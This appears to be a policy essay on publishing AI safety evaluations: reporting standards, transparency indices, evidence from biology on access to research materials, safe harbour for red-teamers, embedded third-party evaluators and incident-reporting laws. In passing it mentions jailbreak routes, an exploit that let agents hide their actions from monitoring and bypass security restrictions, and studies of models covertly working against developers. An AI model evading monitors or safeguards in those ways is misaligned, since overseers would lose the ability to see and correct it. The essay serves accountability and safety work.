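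OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, which would have hidden o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI didn't conceal this, since it stated which version it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but few readers could have guessed how much the format mattered.

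Scores can be hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* generally warns against comparing its latest scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A customer therefore can't tell from two system cards whether the newer model is safer. OpenAI partly solves this by running the latest version of the test on a few of its older models.

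Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests with those of its earlier models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three. That is much more alarming than a modest gain over the previous Gemini, although the model was the same. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

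### Disclosure in system cards

STREAM, a standard McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is a checklist of what a report should say about a chemical or biological benchmark. It includes the number of questions, how the company graded the answers, and what score would count as dangerous. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 system cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion at least partly on some test, and for 8 of those, at least one card met it fully. No card met the other seven, even partly.

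Individual reports did much worse than that combined total. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. Each could have improved its report by adding a kind of information that a competitor had already published.

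None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Missing details about the testers' effort are particularly serious for dangerous abilities, because a low score might mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but not how it would combine them, so an outsider can't tell whether any test results would have changed its conclusion.

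These were probably some of the best reports available, since Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot. They are also old by now and predate the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

Smaller developers seem to report less about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It reports that more than 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance scores. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in any depth.

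Reuel and colleagues studied a different part of the problem, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and declining in some areas, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders can measure bias and harmful content by using the model, but only the developer knows where its training data came from or what it paid content moderators. The study left out biosecurity evaluations, so its findings may not apply to dangerous capabilities.

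### Transparency indices

The 2026 AI Index compares what the developers of seven well-known models reported. Nearly all of them gave scores on standard capability benchmarks, but the equivalent table for safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks was mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. Stanford HAI cautions that the companies do test safety internally but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks, so an empty cell doesn't mean that a company skipped the work. Still, a customer can compare these models' published programming scores far more easily than their safety scores.

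Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) produced the broadest measure of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. They asked companies to submit reports, collected the information themselves for six that had not, and let companies respond before finalising the scores. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

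Part of the fall may come from changes in the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and included new companies such as xAI. But the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all fell, by between 2 points for Amazon and 37 for Mistral. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, which a change in the scoring can't explain. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

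Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with safety tests. On those that do, Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish risk evaluations, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much the overlap affected the scores.

The index also gives some evidence about why companies disclose. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The hospital example suggests why this might matter. A cautious customer like the hospital won't buy without a credible result, so a company that is 90% sure its model is safe can expect to win that customer nine times in ten by testing and publishing. The small business would buy anyway, so publishing can only lose the company that sale. Companies whose customers resemble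 the small business therefore have much less reason to publish. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the index covers only 13 companies and Amazon, which also focuses on business customers, scored in the middle.

So did Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the other four members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a very high one. That looks like a partial version of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, in which customers notice when a company is conspicuously silent but don't reward it for giving more detail than usual.

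### Results that reveal hazards

Some companies have good reasons to leave details out of the evaluation results they publish. A description of how testers got the best performance from a model could help an attacker do the same, and an example question about a virus might contain dangerous information.

The hospital needs to know what the company tested, how hard the testers tried, and how far it can trust the answer, but it doesn't need the dangerous details. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the most sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication. Publishing one example out of several hundred would also do little to contaminate the test. When details can't be made safe to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's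 statement in the report.

This answer is convincing for most of what the system cards omitted, because learning how many questions a test had or how human experts did on it doesn't make anyone more dangerous. It is less convincing for the testers' methods, where the useful details may also be the hazardous ones. For those, readers have to rely on the independent body's word, and q depends on how careful and independent that body is.

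### Rewards for looking safe

Another objection is that public scores encourage companies to improve the score rather than the model. A company can tune its model to a public test, or make itself appear more open without publishing anything that would help a customer. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. They may have been more open, or their higher scores may partly reflect the effort they put into the index.

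The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's grades. In its summer 2026 edition, eight of the nine companies got a better grade for information sharing than for risk assessment, which covers how well they test their models. The ninth, Meta, got D+ for both. This gap may not mean that companies are better at communicating than at testing, because the institute counts several things towards information sharing that reveal little about whether a model is safe, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

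Even a perfect report can describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A company could give the number of questions, the margins of error and the expert scores for a test that has nothing to do with making a weapon. A careful reader could at least notice this from the report, but not from the score alone.

Pressure to publish could also lead companies to test less. If customers punish a bad result but treat an untested model as average, a company that suspects a problem is better off not testing for it. Customers could remove this incentive by treating a missing test as severely as a failed one, but only if they know which tests a responsible company would have run. A shared list of expected tests would help them, even if some of the tests stayed private.

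Companies could make selective reporting harder by announcing their tests in advance. Social scientists do something similar when they register a study before collecting data, and STREAM asks whether a company registered in advance what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Suppose a company names ten tests and the scores that would worry it before running them, then reports only seven results. Customers can see that three are missing and draw their own conclusions, as Grossman and Milgrom expected. The list doesn't reveal any prompts or questions. A company could still run a trial version of each test before deciding what to announce, so the announcement is more credible if it comes before the model has finished training.

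## How much research is lost when results and models stay closed?

A hospital can act on a credible conclusion about a model without seeing the tests behind it, but researchers usually need the prompts, the data or the model itself to check a finding or build on it. If they can't get these, some studies never happen, and that loss is hard to measure. The best estimates of it come from biology, where access to cells, mice and gene sequences has sometimes changed suddenly for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was.

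### What closure costs

Some research effort is lost to duplicated work. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, a study of how biologists share research materials, Furman and Stern (2010) point out that scientists who can't rely on another lab's cells have to spend considerable effort verifying them. Some duplication is useful, because a second team that independently reaches the same result confirms it. But if both teams keep their results secret, they lose this benefit because neither knows the other has done the work.

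Closed research can also leave errors undiscovered. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, a particularly strong cell line, had contaminated dozens of other lines that biologists used widely in the 1970s. The discovery cast doubt on decades of cancer research, including work by Nobel laureates. Furman and Stern trace the problem to incentives. All scientists benefit from reliable materials, but each has little reason to spend time checking them, and some would rather nobody looked closely at their own published results. Sceptics could test those cells because labs shared them, but outsiders can't check a private safety test, so its errors can last a long time, as FrontierMath's did.

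Keeping results and models closed also shuts out people whose questions the owner can't foresee. In the late 1960s, biologists discovered the microbe *Thermus aquaticus* in Yellowstone's hot springs. It had no obvious practical use when it entered a public collection. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize. An owner who shared the microbe only with people who had a clear use for it would probably have turned him away.

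Finally, the cost of access can stop a study before it begins. Suppose a researcher has 20 unconventional ideas, each with a 5% chance of leading to a discovery worth 100. Each idea is worth 5 on average. If access costs 1 per idea, she will try them all and make one discovery on average. If access costs 10, she will try none. A conventional project that is certain to produce something worth 50 would go ahead at either cost. High access costs therefore deter speculative research most, and the owner of the closed results or models may not notice the loss because plenty of conventional projects still go ahead.

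### Cell lines that moved to a public collection

Furman and Stern studied biological resource centres, which store cells and microbes, check their identity and supply them to any qualified lab. These centres tend to hold the most important materials, so comparing papers whose materials are in a centre with other papers would be misleading. Furman and Stern therefore needed cases where materials had moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their importance.

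Furman and Stern found three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest biological resource centre. Two had belonged to research institutes with funding problems, and the third moved because the scientist who ran it changed jobs. The materials came from 108 papers. Furman and Stern matched each paper with a similar one from the same journal and year, then compared how citations to the two groups changed after the move.

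Citations to the papers rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The effect grew from about 40% in the years just after the move to more than 125% ten years later. Citations from papers that spanned several fields rose by more than 150%, while citations from single-field papers fell slightly. To check whether scientists had merely switched from one material to another, Furman and Stern also looked at closely related papers by the same scientists. Citations to those papers rose as well, which suggests that the research had expanded.

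These materials had been available before the move, without patents or formal contracts restricting access. The result therefore combines the effects of easier access and better quality control, which Furman and Stern couldn't fully separate. The sample is also small, and nearly all of it comes from two collections that moved in the early 1980s. Still, a lot of research evidently goes undone when access depends on an informal promise to share on request.

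The gain was largest for papers with a moderate number of citations before the move. An owner who opened only the most cited results would therefore miss much of the benefit.

### Access to engineered mice

In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached two agreements with the chemical company DuPont, which controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had previously needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. After the agreements, they filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee. DuPont also gave up its claims on discoveries that academics made with the mice.

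*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment, tracking citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 engineered mice. Roughly a tenth were Cre-lox or Onco mice, and most of the rest were knock-out mice, which scientists make by a method the agreements didn't cover. If citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose relative to the others after 1999, the agreements were the likely cause.

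Citations rose by 20% to 40% in an early version of the study. Most of the extra citations came from researchers and institutions that hadn't worked with the mouse in question before. The new papers also used more keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse, a sign that research was going in new directions. New directions aren't necessarily good ones, but one would expect this pattern if access costs had been stopping speculative work.

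A 2009 draft by Murray and colleagues found that research on both types of mice grew at the stage where the restriction had applied. DuPont had tightly limited the distribution of Cre-lox mice, and citations to them afterwards rose in basic research journals. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed further licences as they moved towards applications, and citations to those mice rose in applied journals.

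### Gene sequences under contract

The private company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera's draft, published in 2001, included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. These genes remained under Celera's terms until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003.

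Celera did not keep these genes secret. Anyone could view the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it in non-commercial research and publish the results. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. It was also public knowledge that the restrictions would end by 2003.

Even these mild, temporary terms seem to have reduced research. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) found that by 2009 Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. However, the public project had prioritized some genes of known medical value, so Celera's may have been less promising to begin with.

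Williams dealt with this in two ways. She compared research on each gene before and after it became free to use, and found that Celera's terms had reduced it by about 0.11 papers a year, or 45% of the average. She also compared the 1,047 genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003, two groups that had attracted similar amounts of research before 2001. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers, but scientists still knew less about what the later group's genes did through the end of her data. The gap was consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year under Celera's terms. Across all her methods, she estimates that the terms reduced research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%.

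Williams suggests that price negotiations between Celera and interested firms broke down, even over genes worth studying, partly because firms usually negotiated after doing the research. By then a firm had already spent its money and was in a weak position to resist Celera's demands. An AI researcher who finds a flaw and only then asks the developer's permission to publish has a similar problem.

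### Why gene patents made little difference

By contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research and commercial investment. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to this later work. They also allowed for the fact that patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, which could make patents seem to encourage research.

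A likely explanation is that patents restrict researchers less at the start of a project. An applicant has to describe the invention publicly, so a scientist can read a patented sequence without signing anything and worry about a licence later, if at all. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they could see the data, and couldn't pass it on. DuPont also relied on patents, but it imposed strict conditions on academics and limited who could get some of the mice. Having to ask first may therefore deter researchers more than the legal right itself. Alternatively, the general practice of patenting genes may have discouraged work on all of them, and comparing successful with unsuccessful applications would then miss the effect.

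| Study | What changed | Comparison group | Effect on later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Stern | Cell lines moved to a public collection | Similar papers from the same journal and year | Citations rose 57–135% |
| Murray and colleagues | DuPont eased its terms for academics | Mice made by methods outside the agreements | Citations rose 20–40% in an early version, mostly from newcomers |
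| Williams | Genes left Celera's control | Other genes, and the same genes before and after | Celera's terms had cut research and products by 20–30% |
| Sampat and Williams | Applicants won or failed to win gene patents | Genes in unsuccessful applications | No important effect |

### From biology to AI models

Safety research also builds on earlier work, so keeping AI models and results closed probably prevents some later research. The percentages may not apply to AI. The loss could be greater there, because after a year's delay a company may have replaced the chatbot being studied, while a gene would be the same.

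The loss could also be smaller, because researchers who can't study a closed model can often study an open one instead, as Nanda did with the J-lens, although the results may not apply to the closed model.

All of these studies count additional research as a benefit. That is reasonable for mice and cell lines, but the additional users of a working jailbreak would include attackers. The biological evidence therefore applies better to interpretability tools, whose users are mostly researchers or engineers, than to dangerous prompts.

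AI models also differ from mice in that their owners sell them as products. A paper on jailbreaks may embarrass the company whose chatbot it tests, whereas a paper on tumours in Onco mice would hardly have embarrassed DuPont. An AI developer can refuse access, favour friendly researchers or alter the model halfway through a study. A company may also withdraw an old model that no longer makes money, whereas a public collection keeps a cell line for decades in case somebody needs it.

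### Legal protection for outside testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affected people who tested models without an invitation. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws, because a tester has to make the same requests as an attacker. Companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension also interrupts a researcher's other work on the same model.

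Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers waited for others to go first and then copied their methods. Some had reason to choose milder topics, such as harmful text instead of more disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. Company programmes gave selected researchers access, but people without connections might never hear back, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

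These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who wanted better access themselves. They include no comparison group and no count of abandoned studies, so they show how research could be lost but not how much. They also describe the situation in March 2024. Outsiders published plenty of attacks in that period despite the risk, including ways past safeguards in languages with little training data and ways to remove safeguards through the companies' own customisation services. Outsiders are well placed to study the language attacks because the companies' own teams are unlikely to cover every language their customers speak.

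Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The US Justice Department set a precedent in computer security in 2022, when it said prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. The 2025 proposal for a shared flaw-reporting channel still asked developers to promise legal protection.

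An attacker could claim to be a researcher to get a protected account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or non-profits could decide who gets one, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Having a university vouch for testers keeps their work from being interrupted, but may exclude people without an affiliation. Anyone can appeal, but researchers lose time while the company decides.

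Neither commitment would give researchers access to a model's internals. When a chatbot refuses a request, a tester can't tell whether the refusal came from a filter, the model itself, or the website cutting off the answer. Finding out may require the model's internal data, a copy from before its safety training, or a version that stays the same throughout the study. Companies rarely offer these for their commercial models, so researchers often have to choose between a widely used model they can only test from outside and a less important one they can study in depth.

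A proper estimate for AI would need an event like the mouse agreements. If a company released the weights of a previously closed model, for example, economists could compare later papers on that model with papers on similar models that stayed closed. They would have to account for why the company chose that model, since it might have done so because researchers were already interested in it or because they weren't.

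### Does closure pay for the research?

The best argument for keeping results closed is that selling access to them funds work that would otherwise not be done. Celera's investors wanted a return, and drug companies were paying it between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data. Williams takes Celera's entry as given and doesn't judge whether it would have sequenced anything without the prospect of those sales. Its entry may also have sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's launch. If so, science was probably better off with Celera's restricted data than without Celera. It would have been better off still if someone had paid Celera a lump sum to release the data, as in the kind of alternative Williams suggests. The payment would have a similar purpose to the subsidy in the four-lab example, and the amount would be just as hard to set.

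The mouse agreements give more direct evidence on incentives. Murray and colleagues found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Their 2009 draft also models how openness can benefit the originator. Suppose an inventor who keeps tight control would earn 10 if somebody developed her idea further, but has a 30% chance of finding such a person. Her expected earnings are 3. If openness cuts the 10 to 6 but raises the chance to 60%, her expected earnings rise to 3.6. If it raises the chance only to 40%, they fall to 2.4, and she would do better to keep control.

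But NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* says the deal opened the technology to research "without compromising DuPont's ability to receive appropriate value from commercial applications". The study therefore tested free academic use while commercial use was still paid for. Both techniques already existed when the terms changed, so the result doesn't show whether a company expecting such terms would have invested in developing them.

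For AI developers, the funding argument is strongest for model weights and training methods, because a competitor who copied them could offer much the same product. It is weaker for restrictions on testers, because asking a chatbot for something it should refuse takes no customers away. The test results might put some customers off, but a company that depends on hiding flaws from its customers has a poor claim to protection. Separating research from commercial use, as NIH and DuPont did, is also easier with a tester's account than with weights. A company can limit what the account is used for and close it if the tester breaks the rules, but a copy of the weights is as useful to a competitor as to a researcher.

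## Can a trusted third party replace open publication?

A company that won't publish jailbreaks for its model or let strangers study the model closely may still give a few outsiders it trusts access to both. Those outsiders check the company's claims and publish their conclusions.

### From confidential access to a public conclusion

Suppose a company has repaired the novel-scene trick and wants to convince its customers without printing the prompt. It could go to a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute, an auditor or a non-profit. The process would have four steps:

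1. The company gives the intermediary the prompt, the model before and after the repair, and its own test results, all in confidence.
2. The intermediary repeats the company's tests and adds variations, such as asking for a film script instead of a novel.
3. The intermediary drafts a report without the details that would help an attacker. The company may ask it to take out trade secrets as well.
4. The intermediary publishes its conclusion, for example that the original prompt worked in 90 of 100 attempts before the repair and 3 of 100 afterwards, but that the film script still worked in 40.

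The variations make this more credible than the company's own word, because the company didn't choose them and might not have reported the 40. The third step is the weak point, because a company has an obvious motive to call an embarrassing number sensitive.

The same process can test a written argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report that covers the danger of models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. The reviewers tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

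This arrangement keeps two benefits of publication. The conclusion is more credible than a company's own claim, and people can learn of a danger without learning how to cause it. It loses most of the benefit of replication, since a reader who doubts the 40 can't rerun the film script. It also loses unplanned work, because a researcher with an unexpected use for a confidential prompt may never learn that it exists, while a biologist in the same position could order a microbe from a public collection.

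An intermediary can recover some of this by offering structured access. *Structured Access*, a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, introduced the term and proposed that developers let people use AI systems through controlled interactions instead of handing out copies. The usual example is a model that stays on the company's servers and answers requests over the internet. The company can block some uses and cut off a user who misbehaves, which it can't do once people have the weights. An institute with a confidential model could similarly accept experiments from outside researchers, run them and send back the results. But someone would have to approve each experiment, and speculative ideas are the hardest to justify in an application.

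### What evaluators see and what they may publish

Several intermediaries already do this kind of work for the largest AI developers, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | What it sees | Who controls publication | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Early versions of some models, by agreement with the developer | The institute for its own reports, the developer for its system card | Some full reports, and summaries in system cards |
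| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with some exceptions | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can publicly question | METR's risk assessments |
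| Apollo Research at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records, for agreed questions | Apollo, subject to redactions whose effect it can explain | Two reports |

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, and METR relies on donations. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model for these tests, so both depend on voluntary agreements.

Companies have given such evaluators early access for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. It named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The company therefore decides which findings are relevant enough to publish, unless the evaluator can also publish on its own.

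METR had broader access in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement reveals no company secrets, but it rules out the possibility that the companies removed the worst findings without telling readers.

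The summer project at OpenAI had no such safeguard. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises and devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The project was clearly useful to OpenAI but less useful to the public, who got a short account of the flaws and no independent confirmation of the repairs.

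### The September 2026 promises

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic has since begun to do this, while OpenAI has started something narrower.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

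NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

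Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators are voluntary and have three tiers. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR does but have similar rights to publish. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval before they publish, so they are in much the same position as evaluators that report through a system card. SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, started in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report.

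OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for pilot projects at four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
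- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

OpenAI has agreed to some useful terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding looks bad.

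A stricter rule covers what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a test was cut short and no document mentions it, OpenAI can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined, so readers would know that something is missing but not whether it was trivial.

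In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. They are short, the evaluators can talk only to certain staff and can't read the company's internal chat, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one OpenAI agreed to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. They may have had reasons to think badly of the company, but the published terms support the claim that the projects fall short of the pledge. Transluce's first assessment will end after six weeks, while an employee's access usually lasts longer. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later projects could still meet the pledge.

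### Tests that only the government can see

Governments may also keep the tests secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). It asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Participation is voluntary.

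The order directs the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments, through their cyber agencies, to develop a classified process for benchmarking these models. It also calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join. For some findings, the clearinghouse could be more useful than a pool of AI labs. For example, if a model finds a flaw in the software that controls a power station, the power company has to fix it, but power companies aren't members of the Frontier Model Forum.

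Classifying a benchmark keeps potentially dangerous questions, such as those about attacking a power grid, out of public view and makes it harder for developers to train on them. But it also prevents outsiders from judging the test, including the company whose model fails it.

A pass-or-fail result can be informative even when the test questions are secret, but less so if readers don't know how accurate the test is. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw, and the classified test catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2.3%. If a reader instead thinks the test is equally likely to catch 80% of flawed models or only 20%, a pass lowers her estimate only to about 5.5%.

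A failing result is harder to use. In the same example, about 36% of the models that fail are sound. A developer that hears only "fail" can't tell whether its model is flawed, let alone where, so it might spend months looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. It would learn far more if the government named the type of failure, such as obeying instructions hidden in email, even without giving examples. Staff with security clearance could perhaps see some of the questions, but they would then have to keep what they learned out of the training process.

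The government could show the public how well the test performs without revealing the questions. Its staff could plant faults in some models, mix those models with sound ones, and report how many of each the test identified correctly.

An episode later in June showed what can happen when the standard is unclear. According to Lau and colleagues, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawal. The administration then imposed export controls, and Anthropic removed both models from public access worldwide because it couldn't identify foreign users in real time.

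Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around Anthropic's safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A severity scale like this could be public, because knowing that an attack must work on most dangerous requests to count as severe doesn't show a developer how to carry one out.

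CAISI is part of the Commerce Department too. A developer may be less willing to show an institute its worst results if another part of the same department can take its product off the market. That power would also give the institute's advice more weight.

In September 2026, a coalition also asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own legislation, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Publishing the rules for a review would weaken it much less than publishing the questions it uses.

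### Sharing, reporting and responding

Laws can require some disclosure, but they differ in what companies must disclose and to whom. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Information sharing, such as labs exchanging jailbreaks, is continuing and usually voluntary, and it helps people prevent future harm. Incident reporting happens after a specific event, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. The developer usually reports to an authority because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage while it is happening.

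The Forum warns that companies will share fewer early warnings if sharing one triggers a duty to report. It adds that officials may miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones if the law covers every minor anomaly, and that receiving a report doesn't give an authority the staff to act on it. These are sensible points, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they also benefit from narrow definitions of what must be reported. If those definitions exclude near misses, people outside the pool may never learn of them.

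The table gives the main features of three sets of rules.

| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | What a company may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer's safety framework, a report on each covered model, and reports of serious incidents | Summaries, where these are needed to manage the risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
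| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used internally | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger security or the public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents | The developer's safety framework | Broadly similar material to California |

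The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code, developers should give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted model reports, unless national security law requires redactions. This makes the AI Office an intermediary between developers and the public. The code also calls for independent evaluators to examine the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

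California makes more of the material public. A company that redacts its published documents has to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It also has to keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later ask for it. The company has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to hire any.

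The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. With a short deadline, officials learn of an incident sooner, but the company may not yet know the cause. One solution is for companies to send a brief notice first and a fuller report later.

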